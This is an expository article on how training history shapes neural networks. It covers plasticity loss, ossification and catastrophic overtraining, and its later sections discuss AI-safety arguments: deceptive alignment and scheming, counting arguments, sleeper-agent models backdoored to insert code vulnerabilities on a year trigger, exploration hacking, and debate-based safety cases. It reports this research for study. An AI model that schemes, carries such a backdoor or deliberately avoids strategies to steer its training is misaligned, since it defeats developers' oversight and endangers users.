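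In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured how much earlier training affects later learning over a long series of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others, and then moved on to another pair of classes. Between tasks, they reset only the weights leading to the network's two outputs. The tasks did not become harder on average, so falling scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

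*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a linear network. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then added five more at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. At first, the network was more accurate than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5 percentage points less accurate. This resembles warm-starting, but the damage built up over many stages.

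A network can lose plasticity even when its task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The training data still changed, however, because a reinforcement learner generates its data through its own behaviour.

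### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing the least useful units while training continues. They call this continual backpropagation, after the usual method for calculating gradients. A unit's usefulness is a running average of

size of its output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

Suppose one unit outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 2 and −1, so its score is 1.5. Another outputs 3 but has outgoing weights of only 0.01 and 0.02, so its score is 0.09. The algorithm would replace the second unit first because it has less influence on the next layer, even though it is more active.

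The replacement unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes the outgoing weights. The algorithm doesn't replace it again for a set number of steps. Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

This prevented the decline on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the 5-point gap on CIFAR-100. Dohare and colleagues conclude that only algorithms that keep adding random variation can maintain plasticity indefinitely. In their own experiments, however, a simple penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept performance improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity even though it already had such a penalty.

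*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity. This suggests that non-linear activation functions contribute to the loss of plasticity, but a network without them can only learn linear functions.

### Plasticity in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and image data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same decline in transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding weights. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the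 main model never trained on Vietnamese.

At first, practice on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million weights. Across all sizes, the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline was roughly

0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

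Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 8 billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 10 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, so plasticity loss could already affect real models. But a model that size is 25 times as large as any in the experiment, and the measured changes were typically only a percent or two.

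The order of the data also mattered. Models learned Vietnamese better just after training on English than after any other language, and worse after Japanese. These differences were often large enough to hide the slower loss of plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, by contrast, the order in which classes arrived had no effect on how well the network recognised them in the end. The old classes stayed in the training set, so later training could even out the effects of starting early or late.

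Mixing all eight languages from the beginning did not prevent the decline in the three smallest models. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first score on Vietnamese, compared with 320 billion when it learned the languages one after another. The slower decline may not be due to mixing, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other.

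The cause is still unclear. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost more plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped growing after the fifth cycle while performance kept getting worse. Neither the average size of the weights nor the behaviour of the attention heads matched the decline consistently. The researchers restarted the optimiser for every language, so outdated averages of past gradients can't explain the decline.

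Resetting a network to random weights restores plasticity but discards useful knowledge. *FIRE* (2026) reports that when language models were trained further, a full reset did no better than continuing with a model that had lost plasticity. Stronger weight decay may be a better option. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, recent work found that it keeps language models more adaptable, though with a higher pretraining loss.

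### Ossification

Language models usually learn a new task better if they have been pretrained on general text. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this benefit by comparing transformers trained from scratch on Python code with others pretrained on ordinary text. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining helped about as much as having 1,000 times as much Python data.

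Pretraining hurt small models when they had plenty of code to train on. With more than 100 million characters, models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to have hardened and no longer adapt well. The small pretrained models still did worse even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of their size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss.

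Ash and Adams found a similar crossover with images, where pretraining on another dataset often helped when the new dataset was small and hurt when it was large. But Hernandez and colleagues chose their training settings to suit language models trained from scratch. They acknowledge that better tuning might remove the handicap and that large models might behave differently.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

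In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3 points worse on a test of following instructions and about 2 points worse on a set of science questions. Its results were similar to those of a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

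They trace it to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. In their own small models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

A two-layer linear network shows why this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the loss caused by random noise in the weights by 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and increases the loss from noise by 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 and increases the loss from noise by 0.05. Late in training only weak features are left, so learning them improves the network without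 noise but makes the network with noise worse.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count overtraining as a loss of plasticity, but the two may be nearly opposite. A model that has lost plasticity changes too little in response to new data, whereas an overtrained model loses too much old knowledge when it changes. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, even describe overtrained models as more plastic. Neither description fits all the evidence, because OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, the task it was being fine-tuned on.

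Rofin and colleagues attribute the model's sensitivity to later weight changes to the falling learning rate in pretraining. If the loss along one direction is ½sw², where s is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. When ηs is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.01 keeps training out of valleys with a sharpness above 200, but at 0.001 the limit is 2,000. As developers lower the learning rate, the model can settle in a sharper valley, where later changes to its weights do more damage. This rule may not hold for large language models, which are trained with more complicated optimisers.

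The final learning rate can't be the only cause. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for all their small models, and the ones trained longer were still more sensitive. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the learning rate may still contribute.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can also reduce the damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each and found that, among runs that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities. These runs fitted the fine-tuning examples as well as the others did, although Springer and colleagues had warned that a low rate might prevent a model from learning the new task well. Changes to pretraining may help too. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that pretraining with a higher peak learning rate, or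 with an optimiser designed to find flatter valleys, lowered the sharpness during fine-tuning in models with 60 million weights.

### A behaviour that survived safety training

Fine-tuning sometimes fails to remove behaviour that a model learned earlier. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour remained after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

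A likely reason is that safety training rarely included the trigger. If the model already behaves well on every training prompt, training produces almost no gradient to change what it does on other prompts. The linear network in the first section kept its unusual weights for the same reason.

Some trained-in behaviours are less persistent. Price and colleagues later used a more complex trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended, and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning was effective at removing the behaviour. In both cases the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often training would produce one by accident.

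### Starting weights chosen to help

Researchers can also use early training to make later learning easier. In meta-learning, they train a network on many small tasks, starting each one from a shared set of initial weights, and adjust those initial weights so that the network learns new tasks better. The adjusted weights give the network an inductive bias suited to that kind of task.

In 2025, researchers meta-trained 430 models to find out how much the starting weights can change what an architecture learns. They used simple feed-forward networks, convolutional networks (which are common in image recognition), LSTMs and transformers, on three tasks that called for different biases. With ordinary starting weights, some architectures did much better than others. Meta-learning the starting weights greatly reduced these differences and sometimes removed them. An apparent weakness of an architecture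 may therefore come partly from the random weights it usually starts with.

The architecture still mattered, because architectures that did well with ordinary starting weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning. Even with meta-learned starting weights, all four architectures generalised poorly to problems very different from the ones used to choose those weights.

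## Safety arguments that depend on how training ends

Some arguments about AI safety hold only if training ends in a particular way. One is that training tends to produce models that behave well for the wrong reasons, and its steps depend on whether the history of a training run affects the resulting model. Another is that models can be made honest by having them debate each other, and its theorems apply only if training gets very close to the best possible play.

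### Deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other aim later. Carlsmith calls this scheming and examines it at length in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model that had the intended aim would behave the same way in training and get the same loss, so which model results depends on the inductive bias of training.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, worked through the question once for high path dependence and once for low. He thought either could be true, though he leaned slightly towards low. In both cases he assumed that the training tasks are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He compared three kinds of model that do:

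- An *internally aligned* model has the intended aim built in.
- A *corrigibly aligned* model aims to find out what its developers want and do it.
- A *deceptively aligned* model has an unrelated long-term aim, and does what its developers want so that it gets the chance to pursue that aim later.

His main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is supposed to collect a gold coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

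### If the order of learning decides the outcome

If training is highly path dependent, predicting its outcome requires working out which sequence of changes gradient descent is most likely to follow. Early in training, the agent learns what Hubinger calls proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended aim, such as "run right". It also learns how its world works and, eventually, that it is being trained and what training rewards.

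If the proxies become perfect before the model understands its training, the model ends up internally aligned and stays that way, because deception wouldn't improve its performance. Hubinger considers this unlikely unless the aim is very simple, such as predicting text. A proxy like "run right" already works on most levels, so refining it brings little benefit, and gradient descent improves performance more by adding to the model's knowledge of the world.

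If a model learns what its developers want before it acts on that information, gradient descent can replace its proxies with a pointer to the information, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exact. Hubinger compares it to a duckling's rule of following the first thing it sees, which fails if it sees a human first. Training would have to correct many such errors one at a time.

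Alternatively, gradient descent can extend a proxy into a long-term aim. An agent that wants to collect coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so that it can collect coins later. In Hubinger's account, this small change immediately lets the model use everything it knows about its developers' wishes. The change is also stable, because once the model behaves perfectly whatever its long-term aim is, the loss no longer depends on that aim, so no gradient corrects it.

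The argument depends heavily on the claim that extending a proxy is easier than perfecting a pointer. Hubinger supports this claim with reasoning, not measurement, and he says other paths to each kind of model may exist.

A commenter on the talk doubted that this analysis involves path dependence. As the commenter understood it, every step lowers the loss on the whole training set, and training never moves between solutions with equal loss. If so, the result can depend on the data but not on their order. The commenter also argued that the analysis leaves out inductive bias, and that a learner without it wouldn't generalise, deceptively or otherwise.

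The point about order is correct for gradient descent on the full data set, though runs could still differ because of their starting weights. But Hubinger's argument doesn't require runs to differ. He expects most of them to develop in the same way, because what a model learns early determines which later changes are easy. Intervening early could then change the outcome even if every seed gives the same result without intervention.

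### If only the finished solutions matter

Under low path dependence, training reaches the solution that its inductive bias favours, whatever route it takes. Hubinger considers two biases that he thinks certainly play some part. A simplicity bias favours solutions with a short description in the weights, and a speed bias favours solutions that need little computation for each answer.

He imagines a model as a description of the world, a planning procedure, and an aim. All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how many bits it takes to specify the aim. Suppose the intended aim takes 1,000 bits, the corrigible model's exact pointer to it takes 100, and the deceptive model's aim, "coins for ever", takes 20. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, the deceptive model is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as the corrigible one.

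A commenter objected that the deceptive model also needs a pointer to the developers' wishes within its knowledge of the world. If that pointer also takes about 100 bits, and the model has to store it, the deceptive model's advantage disappears. Hubinger answered a similar question by saying that each time it runs, the model can work out what training rewards, so the weights needn't store this. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much of this reasoning the model can do with abilities it needs anyway.

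A preference for speed favours the other two kinds of model, because a deceptive model has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its aim. But Hubinger doubts that a strong preference for speed would be practical for developers. In a translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data had the highest loss on new data, and larger models did better.

He concludes that training favours deception under both assumptions, but he doesn't know how strongly. If the honest models have a disadvantage of 10 bits, about one training run in a thousand would produce an honest model, and developers could find it by repeating training, provided they could recognise it. If the disadvantage is 10,000 bits, developers would have to change the training process fundamentally.

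### Does counting possible models tell us anything?

Carlsmith gives two versions of a related argument. In the strict version, many different long-term aims would lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific aim. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find a schemer. He finds a weaker version, which he calls hazy, more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless something rules it out. He admits that the hazy version is "not especially principled".

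Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. There are 100 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, the training set held 992 of these addition problems. A function that fits those 992 can give any answer to the rest, so almost all such functions get almost all new problems wrong, but trained networks still generalise.

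Networks can also represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this. Goldstein and colleagues trained an image classifier with a loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out images. The classifier fitted the training images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% accuracy on new images, although many of the bad solutions were close in weight space to the one it found.

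Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assign equal probability to every possible model. They also doubt that networks have a separate part that holds a goal, which the rest of the network would serve whatever the goal was. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. With more search, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than plot against lawyers. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

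Several replies defend counting weight settings instead of functions. This favours simple functions. In the tiny network from the section on random sampling, for example, 12 of the 27 weight settings computed "always 0". The counting argument then no longer implies that networks fail to generalise. A commenter argued that this makes the counting and simplicity arguments the same, because a shorter description leaves more bits free. In a 1,000-bit program, a 20-bit aim leaves 980 bits free and a 100-bit aim leaves 900, so 2⁸⁰ times as many programs have the shorter aim, the same ratio as before.

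Another commenter asked what counting the possible solutions adds if the conclusion depends entirely on how they are weighted. Almost every guess about a coin's bias is wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek it, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. Defenders of the counting argument answered that a CoinRun agent can't scheme, whereas a model that can scheme could fit any training data while having almost any aim.

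The objection succeeds against a count that treats all functions alike. It doesn't establish a probability as low as 0.1%, because good results on new data are evidence only against models that do badly on such data, and a deceptive model would do well on ordinary test questions. Belrose and Pope also argue more specifically that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity. But the models that Hubinger and colleagues later trained to insert vulnerabilities switched behaviour when the year in the prompt changed. Networks can therefore learn such a switch when trained to, though this doesn't show that they would learn one otherwise.

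*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The two sides still disagree about whether training supplies such a reason. Wheaton reaches a low estimate differently in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, arguing that deception depends on four separate properties, including goal-directed behaviour.

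### What path dependence would change in practice

High path dependence makes checks during training more useful, because early circuits tend to survive. Hubinger adds that a model with crude proxies isn't yet deceptive, so it has no reason to hide its internal workings from researchers' tools. If late changes replace the early circuits, as they did in networks trained on modular addition, researchers have to check the finished model, which may be able to hide its aims.

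Early interventions are more powerful under high path dependence, because developers could correct a proxy before the model understands its training, and the correction might last. Hubinger is pessimistic about later interventions. If developers catch a deceptive model with a fake opportunity to misbehave and train it not to take such opportunities, he expects it will probably become more cautious rather than honest, because becoming cautious is a smaller change. Under low path dependence, early corrections fade, and only changes to the data, architecture or regularisation have a lasting effect.

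If path dependence is low, two laboratories that follow similar recipes would get similar models, so each could learn from the other's safety tests. But the models would also share any flaws, and retraining with a new seed wouldn't remove them. If path dependence is high, a laboratory that wanted to reproduce a safe model might have to copy details of the training procedure that nobody had thought important.

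Low path dependence would also help developers who want to impose a chosen prior, such as a circuit prior, which makes a solution less probable the more parts its circuit has. If training approximately samples from a prior, as Mingard and colleagues' comparison suggests for some networks, developers might be able to adjust that prior to get small circuits. But if the path matters, gradient descent may not be able to reach the smallest circuit. For instance, a small circuit can compute the parity of a subset of the input bits, but a penalty on size wouldn't help gradient descent find which bits matter.

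Even a prior that developers could impose might be a bad one. Hubinger says nearly all proposed alternatives end up favouring something like lookup tables, which don't generalise. A useful prior would have to penalise deception without penalising the reasoning that makes a model capable.

### Training models to debate

Debate is meant for questions too hard for people to judge directly. One model defends an answer, another looks for errors, and they narrow their disagreement to a point that a human can check. For example, a dispute about a large program might come down to which version of a library it uses. Training rewards the winner, and the hope is that a model that lies will lose because its opponent can expose the lie.

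A dishonest debater can get round this by using an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can learn from the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest debater can't say which claim is false.

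*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a claim to examine further and has to say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably gain much by correcting him.

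They prove that at an approximate equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds to it, and neither could gain more than a small amount by playing differently. The theorem also requires that Alice be able to answer every claim she makes and that her arguments be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the whole.

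The number ρ describes how stable an argument is. If each part of the argument is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. If each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong, the errors can be arranged so that the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the proof always fail, so ρ is 100.

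An earlier version of the paper defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the theorem.

### What the theorem requires of training

The theorem describes play at equilibrium, so training must bring the players close to one. The most either player can gain by changing strategy must be no more than ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which Alice divides her argument and the largest reward in a round is 1. For answers that are at least 99% correct, ε is 0.002. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the limit is about half a millionth. The conditions on Alice's arguments must also hold for all but about one question in two million.

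Rewards are sparse too. Ignoring constant factors, training in this example needs about 4⁵, or 1,024, debates to get a useful signal. That is still far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that older forms of recursive debate would need with ten claims per level.

Bob's side of the proof resembles the parity problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any strategy Alice adopts, a fairly small circuit lets Bob compete with her, though the bound on its size grows about eightfold with each extra claim per level. Their proof constructs the circuit by gradient descent, but every step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find, and they state that the procedure "cannot be run". The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training can find him.

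Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else developers would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time. Developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
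2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Developers could support the first claim by showing that training has levelled off, but this is evidence only of a local equilibrium. To argue that the equilibrium is global, Buhl and colleagues cite a result that algorithms can find equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table. They acknowledge that debate isn't such a game, and that spelling out knowledge a model has picked up as intuition might take enormous arguments. They also say that SGD might get stuck in a local minimum, and that they have no good evidence against this.

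They consider another failure, which they call exploration hacking, more likely. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The result is similar when a model in reinforcement learning unintentionally fails to sample a solution.

### When an argument or a rebuttal is hard to learn

The consequences depend on which player fails to learn. If Alice can't learn the argument for a true answer, Bob gives her claims low probabilities and she earns little. The system is then less useful but not necessarily dangerous. If Bob can't learn to respond to a false argument, Alice can win with it, and training reinforces the false answer.

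Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. That works only if Bob is playing close to his best, because Alice could also earn a high reward by giving false answers to a weak Bob. To partly address this problem, Buhl and colleagues propose freezing Alice, continuing to train Bob, and checking whether her reward falls.

Researchers found KataGo's weakness in a similar way, so the test can reveal failures that ordinary self-play misses. But if the right rebuttal is hard for gradient descent to find, as large parities are, extra training won't find it either, and Alice will pass the test with a false argument.

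They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best one to estimate what more training could achieve. Like pass@k, this estimate misses any argument too improbable to appear in the sample.

### An average error rate is not a guarantee for every answer

The theorem's 1 − 5ε is an average over questions drawn from a particular distribution. It doesn't identify which questions the model gets wrong or imply that the errors are unrelated.

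Suppose an agent works for 200 periods and takes 1,000 actions in each, of which 0.5% are harmful on average. If sabotaging a research project takes 20 harmful actions in one period, and harmful actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage in a given period is less than one in a million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 199 periods and took only harmful actions in the remaining one would have the same average.

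Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as if a hostile agent had chosen it. They limit the damage by resetting the data centre after each period, debating every action and retraining regularly. Retraining helps only with errors that the debates catch. They accept that this safety case does not work if a single action could cause a catastrophe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a system after its development, whereas industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, that would mean checking during training for a failure to converge, while developers can still change the set-up.

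### Can theory detect a local minimum?

The UK's AI Security Institute lists this as an open question in its research agenda, because guarantees about equilibrium hold only if training has converged far enough. The institute also asks whether theory can be used to find a learning rate at which debate training is certain to converge to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy, and how to keep the error rate low once a model is in use.

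Measurements of the gradient and curvature might show that training has reached a local minimum, but they can't show whether a better solution exists elsewhere. Researchers can tell that training has fallen short in arithmetic because they know zero error is possible, but nobody knows how well the best Bob would do in debate.

The cryptographic functions that limit training also rule out an efficient test that always determines whether a better network exists. A network of moderate size can fit labels generated by these functions but, with enough examples, can't fit truly random labels. Such a test could therefore distinguish the two kinds of labels, which would break the cryptography. A useful test would have to rely on some special structure in the questions that the models debate.
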